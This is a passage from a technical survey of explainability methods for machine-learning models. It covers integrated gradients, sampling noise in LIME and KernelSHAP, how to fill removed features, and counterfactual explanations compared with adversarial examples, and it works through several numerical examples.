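2. Create m inputs at equal steps along the straight line from x′ to x. For a photograph, these are progressively brighter copies.
3. Calculate the gradient at each step and take the average.
4. Multiply the average for each input number by the distance that number has traveled.

In the limit of infinitely many steps, the score of input number i is:

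score of i = (x_i − x′_i) × integral from α = 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′)

Here F is the network's output, and ∂F/∂x_i is its gradient with respect to input i. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

For F = x₁ × x₂ at the point (2, 3), with (0, 0) as the blank input, the inputs along the straight line are (2α, 3α), where α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, or 3α, which averages 1.5 over the path. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives x₁ a score of 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, or 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 gives x₂ a score of 3. The scores add up to 6, the value of F at (2, 3).

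Setting x₁ to zero while leaving x₂ at 3 lowers the output from 6 to 0. Setting only x₂ to zero does the same. Removal therefore gives each input a score of 6, twice its score under integrated gradients, and the removal scores add up to 12 even though the original output was only 6.

*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's output into effects that each input has independently and effects that inputs have only in combination. It reports that 14 attribution methods differ only in how they divide these effects among the inputs. In the product, neither input has an independent effect, since F is 0 at both (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the whole 6 is a joint effect. Removing one input at a time assigns the full 6 to each input, while integrated gradients assigns 3 to each.

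Removing x₁ lowers the output by 6 if x₂ is still present and by 0 if x₂ is already gone, so a score of 3 does not mean that removing x₁ would lower the output by 3.

The Shapley value also gives 3 and 3 here, but it does not always agree with integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ the entire output of 1 because x₁ is always the smaller along the straight line. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2. They concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

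The researchers who introduced integrated gradients argued that it was the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the theory with four sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

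Between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With 20 steps, the formula in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper gives 3.15 for each input of the product, so the total is 6.3 instead of 6. With 300 steps, the total is 6.02. Because of completeness, one can check the total and add more steps if it is too far off.

### What the scores cost

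These are the numbers of queries that researchers have used for a single explanation in the experiments described so far and in Lei You's more recent comparisons:

| Method | Queries | Needs gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49 to 441 | No | No |
| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 | No | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | 512 | No | Yes |
| RISE | 256 to 8,000 | No | Yes |
| Learned masks | 300 | Yes | Slightly |
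| Integrated gradients | 16 to 1,000 | Yes | No |

Modern hardware runs these queries quickly. On three standard image networks, Lei You measured about 0.22 seconds per image for KernelSHAP or RISE with 512 queries. At that rate, 5,000 LIME queries would take about two seconds, plus fitting time. Integrated gradients with 32 steps took 0.03 seconds but needed 50 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14 gigabytes for the sampling methods. On an image network with about a billion weights, the same 32 steps took 1.4 seconds.

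Without gradients, the most effective way to reduce the number of queries is to use fewer, larger units, though this gives a coarser answer. Sixteen patches have 65,536 combinations, so 512 queries cover nearly 1% of them, while for 49 patches the share is negligible. Gradients reduce the number even more if they are available. Without them, adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time, in just one of the orders that the Shapley value averages over, would take 10,000 queries.

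### Sampling noise

LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE choose their altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. Fixing the random seed makes the runs identical but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

The most direct way to measure the noise is to repeat the whole procedure. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and counted how often each unit ranked among the most important. For one newsgroup post about cryptography, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For a post that a classifier had to assign to Christianity or atheism, the words could differ between runs. Deng and colleagues list OptiLIME, S-LIME and BayLIME as later versions of LIME designed to be more stable.

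Repeating everything 100 times takes a lot of computation. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, showed how to estimate the uncertainty from a single run, so the software can report a margin of error with each score and stop when the margins are small enough. For the version of KernelSHAP that they could analyze exactly, the variance is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. The typical error is therefore proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many queries. If 500 queries give a margin of ±0.04, it takes 2,000 to reach ±0.02.

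The same arithmetic explains why RISE needs so many masks. Suppose the network's output varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 4,000 masks, about 2,000 show any given pixel, and the mean over those has a standard error of about 0.007. With 256 masks, the standard error is about 0.027, which could easily hide the difference between an important pixel and its neighbor. Petsiuk and colleagues show some maps with visible background noise, which they attribute partly to sampling.

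Covert and Lee also found that they could reduce the noise with little extra computation by following each random set with its complement, the set of all the units it left out. In "Not bad, fun", a query with "bad" alone gives an estimate of −4 for "bad", while its complement, "not, fun", gives 5. A small sample that included only one of these would give a badly wrong score for the word. Drawing them together makes the errors partly cancel, and in Covert and Lee's experiments the estimates converged considerably faster.

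However, more queries cannot correct a poorly chosen neighborhood. Zhang and colleagues constructed data with eight features in which a decision tree divided the cases into six groups, and three features determined the answer within each group. They trained a random forest on the data and used LIME to explain single cases. For tables of numbers, LIME draws nearby values instead of deleting units. In several groups, it mostly picked the features that separated the groups and missed the ones that mattered inside them. In one such group, sampling ten times closer to the case identified the right three features. If the forest had learned the rule, LIME's original explanation of that case was wrong, and drawing more samples from the original neighborhood would not have corrected it.

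### Is there a correct set of scores?

Even without sampling noise, the algorithms often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the parts in the same order of importance. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

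Deng and colleagues assume that only one set of scores is truly faithful to the model, so they see such disagreement as a sign that some methods must be unfaithful. They suggest that a method is more likely to be sound if it fits several theoretical frameworks. The Shapley value fits five of their seven frameworks and integrated gradients fits four, but they warn that fitting several does not guarantee faithfulness in practice.

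Sarpong and Commey reject the assumption. They argue that every method of this kind depends on choices such as what it means for a unit to be absent, what to compare the input with, and which altered inputs count as close. If so, asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which set of choices one prefers. They want researchers to state these choices alongside the scores, and provide a ten-item checklist for doing so.

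The product example supports Sarpong and Commey, since the scores of 6 and 3 are both correct. But their argument does not apply to every disagreement. Two runs of LIME with the same settings estimate the same quantity, so if they differ, at least one is inaccurate.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

A single score can also conceal different kinds of response. Lei You proposes splitting the response in three. The method, DECAF, begins with a pair of inputs that differ in one factor, such as a gull photographed on a beach and the same gull on a city street. Both start out as the same blurred image and become clear in matching stages. At each stage the experimenter runs the network on both and records the difference in output:

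r(t) = f(first image at stage t) − f(second image at stage t)

The difference between the fully clear images, d, determines how to classify the earlier differences. If d is large enough to matter, earlier differences in the same direction as d count as evidence, and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If d is close to zero, all the earlier differences count as fragility, because the network reacted to something that made no difference in the end.

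Here are two invented pairs with four stages each:

| Pair | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Fully clear | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach or street | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Morning or evening light | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The average response size is 0.2 in both rows. For the beach, it consists of 0.175 evidence and 0.025 contradiction, so the background affects the final answer. For the light, it is all fragility. Evidence, contradiction and fragility always add up to the average size, and calculating them takes no queries beyond those for the stages.

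Lei You tested this on 72 image classifiers by changing the backgrounds of photographs. Among cases with almost the same average response, 96.4% of the time the largest of the three parts matched a behavior the model had shown in separate tests. The average size alone matched 35.0% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because a number that barely varies across these cases can't distinguish between three behaviors. A better comparison is with d, which takes two queries. It was slightly better than the evidence score at detecting when a model relied on the background (0.960 against 0.930, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But in cases where d was near zero, it failed to detect hidden sensitivity, scoring 0.316 against 0.878 for the fragility score.

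Fragility depends heavily on how the images are revealed. When Lei You revealed them patch by patch instead of gradually sharpening the whole picture, fragility more than quadrupled while evidence hardly changed. A high fragility score could mean either that the network was close to changing its answer or only that the half-revealed images were off-distribution.

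## What should replace a part that has been removed?

An image classifier built for color photographs 224 pixels wide and high needs exactly 150,528 numbers as input, so an experimenter who removes a patch has to fill the gap. In many image formats zero means black, so filling the gap with zeros replaces the patch with a black one rather than removing it, and the network has learned about black things.

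A removal score therefore combines the effect of losing the original unit with the effect of adding the replacement value. For example, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, found that blacking out random parts of celebrity photographs pushed a hair-color classifier towards "black hair". If the probability of "blond" drops when a black patch covers someone's hair, one can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing the blond hair and how much from adding the black patch.

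### Common replacement values and how they fail

Grey is a popular alternative to black because it is close to the average color of ordinary photographs. But it can also distort a network's output. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) greyed out the background of a photograph of a freight car. The network's probability for "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there.

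Blurring avoids hard-edged patches but often leaves too much of the original information in the image. Covert and colleagues point out that it does not hide large, smooth objects such as mountains. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs in their entirety, their classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess.

For tables of numbers, researchers often replace a removed unit with its average value. Covert and colleagues show that this approximates averaging the output over realistic values well only if the units are independent and the model is linear (its output is a weighted sum). Suppose a model squares a number that is equally often −1 or 1. The output is always 1, but replacing the number with its average, 0, gives an output of 0. The number therefore gets a score of 1, even though switching between its real values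 never changes the output.

Text models such as BERT are first trained with a mask token that stands for a hidden word. When developers later train the model to classify sentiment, they normally use complete sentences, so the classifier doesn't learn what the mask token should mean for sentiment.

Another option is to copy the missing values from other examples in the data. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may not be. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) notes that this can produce anatomically impossible motion in recordings of human movement.

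A generative model can create a replacement that fits the surroundings, but it may restore the information that the experimenter wanted to remove. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical classifier that recognizes huskies only by the snow behind them. If the experimenter removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, and the classifier's output hardly changes. If the experimenter removes the dog, the generative model replaces it with snow too, which increases the classifier's confidence that the image shows a husky.

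### Why unfamiliar inputs make scores ambiguous

Many of these replacements create off-distribution inputs. The usual complaint is that when the output falls, nobody can tell whether the network lost useful information or reacted to a strange input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this complaint needs strengthening. For a particular trained network, the cause of the drop is clear, because the experimenter changed only the input.

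Their own objection is that people expect the score to reflect what the network learned from its data, but the output for inputs of a kind that never occurred in training depends heavily on the developers' settings and the random initial weights.

They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score a word, the experimenter replaces it with the mask token and subtracts the new output from the old one. Every score therefore depends on the model's output for the mask token alone, and no entry in the dictionary taught the model what that output should be. If it happened to be 0.5, a word with an output of 0.9 would score 0.4. If another training run happened to make it 0.8, the same word would score 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

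Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two tasks, one of which was classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured the accuracy. Since every method removed the same words, any difference in accuracy had to come from the method.

The two best methods were the mask token and an attention mask, which makes the network skip the removed positions. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 percentage points. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and averaging over plausible words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

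The last result is surprising, since plausible words should look the most familiar. But accuracy is only an indirect measure of how strange an input is. A language model might complete "The film was ..." with "great" when the missing word was "dull", and the classifier would then get a normal sentence wrong.

One remedy is to train the model on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with only 5% to 50% of its words left and the same correct answer. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. This is a good solution for developers who plan ahead, but it doesn't help with a model already in use, because a retrained model may produce its outputs for different reasons.

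### Realistic substitutes for parts of images

In images, the obvious way to avoid strange inputs is to use an inpainter, a generative model that fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings. To test this, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and ran a classifier on the results. A good replacement should make the classifier fail, except where the background hints at the answer.

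Ademi and colleagues measured how strange the altered pictures were by calculating how far altered faces lay from the training faces in a network's internal representation, allowing for normal variation among faces. A higher score means a stranger picture.

| Replacement | Birds still classified correctly | Strangeness score for faces |
|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 92.3% | 413 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 496 |
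| Grey | 13.3% | 611 |
| Inpainting | 8.9% | 418 |
| Random noise | 4.4% | not measured |
| Black | not measured | 717 |
| Average color of the segment | not measured | 423 |

Faces with black patches scored as stranger than the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, which scored 640. Blur looked more natural than grey but left twice as many birds recognizable. Picard and colleagues compared 11 replacements and found a similar trade-off, in which those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Most of the replacements also failed a simpler test, because the network still confidently assigned a class to a picture made entirely of the replacement.

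Inpainting does well in both columns, but it can give a square a score near zero just because the square's content is easy to guess from the rest of the picture. When Agarwal and Nguyen put a grey square over part of the freight car, its probability fell from 0.832 to 0.391. When they inpainted the same square instead, the probability was 0.840, because the inpainter had completed the car. Removing the entire car with the inpainter lowered the probability to 0.001.

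The inpainter can also fill a gap with the wrong content. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in an image and had the inpainter generate the background, it filled the scenery with bits of feather and beak.

*POMELO* goes further and drops the idea of removing separate patches. It is a version of LIME that alters the whole picture:

1. A reversible generative network, called a normalizing flow, turns the face into a list of numbers.
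2. The method mixes this list with a random one and turns the result back into a picture, which gives a realistic but different face.
3. For each segment, the method records how similar the new picture is to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It fits LIME's sum to these similarities instead of to a list of which segments are present.

The altered faces had a strangeness score of 398, about the same as real photographs. Ademi and colleagues also tried a diffusion model, another kind of image generator, which scored 415. Making 1,000 altered pictures took about 5 seconds with the flow and 2 seconds with ordinary LIME. The flow's maps also matched human outlines of the hair better than LIME's did. This is some evidence for the flow, but weak, because a network may not use the pixels that a person would. The researchers also tested the maps by covering pixels, but each method tended to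 do best when the test used that method's own replacement, so they drew no firm conclusion about which maps were more faithful.

Picard and colleagues tried to construct an image that is blank for one specific network. They adjusted an image until the activations in the layer just before the output were as close to zero as possible. The resulting image gave a better trade-off than existing replacements, but the method requires access to the network's internals and a new blank image for every network.

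### Should the replacement fit the units that remain?

Completing the freight car is one case of a more general dispute about whether replacement values should depend on the units that remain. Marginal methods ignore those units and draw values from all the data, while conditional methods draw only from cases that agree with them. Suppose a table lists age and blood pressure, and the experimenter removes the blood pressure of an 80-year-old. A marginal method replaces it with blood pressures from people of all ages, while a conditional method uses only those of 80-year-olds.

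A very small model shows why the choice of replacement matters. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both average zero. We want to explain the model's output of 1 on the input (1, 1).

| Units kept | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. If the experimenter keeps x₂ = 1, a marginal method still draws x₁ from all the data, so the output averages 0. A conditional method knows that x₁ must be 1 as well. Averaging over the two possible orders of arrival gives these Shapley values:

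Marginal: x₁ gets ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1, and x₂ gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Conditional: x₁ gets ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5, and x₂ gets the same

The conditional method gives half the credit to x₂, an input that the model never uses. This doesn't break the rule that a unit that never makes a difference gets a Shapley value of zero, because the rule applies to the outputs in the table, and x₂ does make a difference to those in the conditional column.

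Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use almost the same example to argue for marginal methods. They regard the numbers fed into a program as the causes of its output. An experimenter can set x₁ to any value without changing x₂, however closely the two are linked in the outside world. To find the effect of x₁, the experimenter should set it this way and let the other inputs vary as they normally do. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation because they are easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal average is the right quantity, and they wanted to stop people from trying to bring it closer to the conditional one.

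Covert and colleagues argue for conditional methods. If a model estimates the probability of a disease from age and blood pressure, its estimate from age alone should be a proper probability too. The laws of probability then require averaging the model's estimates over the blood pressures of people of that age. No other way of removing units is consistent with the real data, unless the units are independent. If the model is also as accurate as possible, the scores can be read as measuring the information that units carry about the answer. In the small example, x₂ carries all of it, since anyone who knows x₂ can predict the output.

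Marginal methods also have to query the model on pairs such as (1, −1), which never occur. This does no harm when the model returns x₁. A second model that returns 101x₁ − 100x₂ always agrees with the first on real data, because x₁ and x₂ are equal there. Both models get conditional scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but the second gets marginal scores of 101 and −100. Those scores are a useful warning if x₁ and x₂ might ever differ, for instance because someone enters one of them wrongly. Otherwise they describe behavior that will never occur in use.

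In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. However, the model was linear (on the scale they used), so a feature's marginal score was its weight times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly that amount, so the test strongly favored the marginal ranking.

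For the opposite case, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to pick one gene from each group of similar genes and ignore the rest. Conditional scores spread credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But marginal scores did about as well with a different kind of model that spreads its weights over similar genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

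Crediting unused inputs can be helpful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths using four features, not including body mass index. Conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features such as waist size. Such scores could also reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a protected characteristic that it isn't given.

*POMELO* also changes correlated features together. Ademi and colleagues explain that if every blond celebrity had blue eyes, their method would alter hair and eyes together and highlight both. They consider this useful for finding accidental correlations in the data, but it is less useful for finding out whether the network uses the eyes.

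Counterfactual probing studies the model, so marginal methods seem the better default. Chen and colleagues agree that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option that uses causal knowledge, such as that age may affect blood pressure but not the other way round. The method can then separate a feature's direct effect on the output from its effect through other features.

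### What researchers recommend now

Researchers disagree about which approach is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common software uses marginal values, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that conditional values have become standard. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the version analysts found clearest draws each missing feature separately, though it also creates the most impossible combinations.

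Papillon and colleagues recommend deciding which question to ask before choosing a replacement. They built artificial movement data for which they could calculate the correct marginal and conditional scores. In one test, filling with zeros had an error of 0.00 against the marginal scores and 0.25 against the conditional ones (the error is one minus the correlation). A study that graded every method against conditional scores would have marked zero-filling as inaccurate, even though it matched the marginal scores.

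They advise using a generative model only after checking that it can reconstruct hidden parts well, and otherwise using a marginal method. In the same test, two generative models they had trained showed errors of 0.12 and 0.41 against the conditional scores, so the check is necessary. Sarpong and Commey likewise warn that a generative model is one more model to verify. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a simpler conditional method, which takes the missing values from the training examples that are most similar in the remaining units.

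For text classifiers, Hase and colleagues recommend training on incomplete texts where possible, and otherwise using the mask token or the attention mask.

Pathologists, who examine tissue under the microscope, have a particular reason to avoid blank patches, because no real tissue looks like them. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) say in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that such patches distort the scores. They recommend blurring the region, filling it with neighboring tissue, or varying its colors as different stains would.

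These three replacements test different things. Changing the colors leaves every cell in place, so it tests sensitivity to the stain rather than whether the region matters. Blurring hides the details of cells but may leave larger patterns visible. Replacing the region with neighboring tissue comes closest to removing it, but if that tissue is also cancerous, the output may stay the same even if the network relies on the tumor. The replacement for a tumor region should therefore come from healthy tissue.

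## How is the smallest change that flips the output found?

To find a minimal edit, the experimenter fixes the desired output and searches for an input that produces it. The search supplies the new values, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose them. The experimenter must still decide how to measure the size of a change, and this decision can determine which edit the search finds.

### Wachter's formula

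Most methods build on a formula that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. For an original input x and a target output y′, they look for the counterfactual input x′ that minimizes:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is a penalty for missing the target, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how much a miss counts compared with distance. The search has four steps:

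1. Start with random values for x′.
2. Use gradients to adjust x′ slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat until it stops falling.
3. Raise λ and continue until the output is close enough to the target.
4. Try other random starting points and keep the best result, since a single search can get stuck.

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score of 2a + b − 4, where a and b are two facts about the applicant, and approves scores of zero or more. An applicant at (1, 1) scores −1, so the target is 0. With the square of the straight-line distance as d, the formula gives:

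| λ | Counterfactual input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.33, 1.17) | −0.167 |
| 10 | (1.39, 1.20) | −0.020 |
| 100 | (1.40, 1.20) | −0.002 |

The results approach (1.4, 1.2), the nearest point with a score of 0, but always fall slightly short of it. Someone who needs an approval should therefore aim for a score slightly above 0.

### The distance decides the reason

The closest point to (1, 1) with a score of 0 is (1.4, 1.2), at a straight-line distance of 0.447. But if distance means the sum of the absolute changes, (1.4, 1.2) is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 away, and the closest point is (1.5, 1), which changes only a and is 0.5 away. The bank would tell the applicant that both a and b were too low if it used the first distance, but that only a was too low if it used the second.

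Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each absolute change by how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation) before adding the changes up. If b typically varies four times as much as a, raising b by 1 counts as a smaller change than raising a by 0.5. The nearest edit is then (1, 2), and the explanation becomes that b was too low. All three edits are correct about the model, since each brings the score to 0.

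The same thing happened with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student whose predicted grade was above average, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. With plain squared distance, the student's grade average had to fall from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6, while the exam score barely moved. With the recommended distance, the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4 and the grade average stayed the same.

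The edits for the two Black students in the example also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The edits for white students did not change race, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a minimal edit includes only some of the changes that would have made a difference.

### Searching with queries alone

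Gradients require access to the model's internals, and they don't work on tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) because their output changes in jumps. The Growing Spheres method only needs to query the model. It samples random inputs close to the original and, if none flips the output, moves outward to a slightly larger shell. Once it finds a flip, it restores features to their original values one at a time while the output stays flipped.

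In the loan example, no sample within 0.447 of (1, 1) can succeed. Suppose the first successful sample is (1.52, 1.1), with a score of 0.14. Restoring b to 1 lowers the score to 0.04, which is still positive, so the method returns (1.52, 1).

CFNOW, one of the tools that *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) reviews, similarly looks for any change that flips the output, then improves it. Genetic algorithms keep a pool of candidates and repeatedly mix and mutate the best ones. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) notes that genetic algorithms explore more widely than gradient searches but can be less precise.

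### One input, many minimal edits

Another objection to minimal edits is that there may be many equally small ones. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with three binary features. The output is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), the output is 0, and changing either x₂ or x₃ flips it. Someone who sees only one of these edits learns nothing about the other. Changing x₃ works whatever the other values are, but changing x₂ works only while x₁ stays at 1. The paper's method reports such conditions together with the edit.

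They also tried to list every nearest edit for 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles. The search finished for 3,327 of them, with a median of 19 nearest edits and a maximum of 17,697. These counts depend partly on the distance used, which was the number of features changed, so raising an income slightly and raising it enormously both count as one change. Finer distances can also produce ties. If b typically varies twice as much as a in the loan example, every point on the line from (1.5, 1) to (1, 2) is equally near under the recommended distance.

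The usual response is to return several different edits. Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping the results from different random starts. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, instead searches for k edits together and minimizes:

average penalty for missing the target + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

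K is a table of similarities, in which the entry for edits i and j is 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them). Its determinant, det(K), is larger when the edits differ more. For two edits, it equals 1 minus the square of their similarity, so it is 0 if they are identical. For the edits (1.5, 1) and (1, 2), the absolute differences add up to a distance of 1.5, so the similarity is 0.4 and the determinant is 0.84.

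DiCE also changes the penalty so that it drops to zero once the output is safely past the 0.5 threshold. A squared penalty with a target probability of 1 would keep pushing the input beyond that point, causing unnecessary changes.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on neural networks for four datasets about income, loans and bail. Nearly all of its edits were distinct and flipped the output, even with ten edits per person. Random restarts did much worse on the bail data, where most of the ten edits were duplicates or failed to flip the output.

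One of the people in the income data was a single 22-year-old woman who had finished high school and worked 45 hours a week in a service job. The network predicted that she earned $50,000 or less. DiCE returned four edits that changed this prediction:

| Edit | Changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Master's degree, age 65, married, male |
| 2 | Doctorate, self-employed, age 34 |
| 3 | 33 hours a week, white-collar job, age 47, married |
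| 4 | 57 hours a week, professional school, married |

The set is varied, but none of these changes looks small. Marriage appears in three of them, probably because married people in the data tended to earn more.

### Turning edits into attribution scores

A set of edits can also provide attribution scores. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) computes them by counting how often each feature changes in the edits DiCE generates. In the table above, education, age and marriage would each score 0.75, working hours 0.5, and race 0. The scores were stable under different weights on diversity, with correlations above 0.96 on all the paper's datasets.

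GradCFA, by Sanderson and colleagues, scores each feature during the search by averaging its gradient over all the steps and reporting the size of that average. A feature can therefore get a nonzero score even if the edit doesn't change it. In the loan example, the gradients are always 2 for a and 1 for b, so b gets a score of 1 even if the edit changes only a. Multiplying each average by the distance the feature moved, as integrated gradients does, would give 1 for a and 0 for b in the edit (1.5, 1). These add up to the rise in the model's score, from −1 to 0.

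### Four properties that conflict

Researchers usually judge minimal edits by four properties. Validity means the edit changes the output as intended when the model is run again. Minimality can refer to the total size of the change or to the number of features changed. Plausibility means the altered input could occur in the real data. Diversity is the average distance between the edits in a set.

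Improving one property often makes another worse. The nearest valid edit lies at the model's decision boundary, so rounding a number or retraining the model may undo the flip. Mothilal and colleagues also found that DiCE, which seeks diverse edits, produced edits farther from the original input than methods that aimed only for closeness.

In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict between minimality and plausibility. They calculated the nearest edits for ensembles of 100 trees and checked them with an outlier detector. Between 18% and 96% of the edits passed, depending on the dataset. When they built the same check into the search, every edit necessarily passed, but the median time per dataset, which had ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, rose to between 9.3 and 43.4 seconds. The nearest edits that satisfy the check are also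 at least as far from the original input as the nearest edits found without it.

Another way to get plausible edits is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) generates edits during training and adjusts the model so that they resemble real data, which reduced their implausibility by up to 90%. Like training on incomplete texts, this method does not explain a model already in use.

An explanation can mislead if its edit is not the smallest one that flips the output. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines an edit to a loan application that matches the smallest one except that it also changes the applicant's gender. The applicant would conclude that gender mattered, although it had no effect. DiCE's first edit for the 22-year-old woman also changes her gender, so it may mislead in the same way. Querying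 the model again with "male" changed back to "female" would show whether that change was needed.

### Why adversarial examples explain so little

Researchers who try to fool classifiers solve essentially the same minimization problem. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that for a model whose score is a weighted sum, Wachter's method and two well-known attacks return the same edit under certain settings:

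change = (target − score) ÷ (sum of squared weights) × weights

For the loan applicant, this gives 1 ÷ 5 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2), which matches the straight-line answer. They also compared the methods on neural networks trained on income and bail data. The changes made by Wachter's method and those made by the attacks had an average rank correlation between 0.92 and 0.97.

On a photograph, the smallest change that flips the output is typically tiny and spread over thousands of pixels, and a person can't say what changed. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) treats the two problems as formally equivalent and attributes the difference to the inputs, because the brightness of a single pixel, unlike an income, means nothing to people.

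Freiesleben disagrees, using the example of a classifier that is always right. It would still have minimal edits, such as changing a handwritten 3 into a real 9, but it would have no adversarial examples because nobody could fool it. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while an explanation need not be. Explanations also have to be as close as possible to the original, whereas an attack can succeed from farther away. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that attackers often go far past the boundary to make the model confident in its mistake.

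Freiesleben also explains why image classifiers are so prone to this. Training photographs cover a tiny fraction of possible pixel combinations, and photographs of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to be one that training did not prepare the network for.

Three constraints help separate explanations from attacks. Limiting the number of changed features makes the edit readable. Requiring plausibility keeps the edited input near real data, for instance by searching only among inputs that a generative model can produce. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments on neural networks, searching this way lowered the correlation between explanations and ordinary attacks to between 0.63 and 0.70. But an attack that used a generative model in the same way still matched the explanations almost perfectly, so plausibility alone doesn't separate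 the two. The third constraint, which follows from Freiesleben's argument, is that people should agree that the edited input belongs in its new class.

Someone looking for faults in a model may not want that last constraint. One theory Freiesleben reviews is that adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data that predict the answer but that people don't use. If so, an adversarial example shows what the network relies on, but in a form people can't interpret.

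### How hard is it to find the smallest edit?

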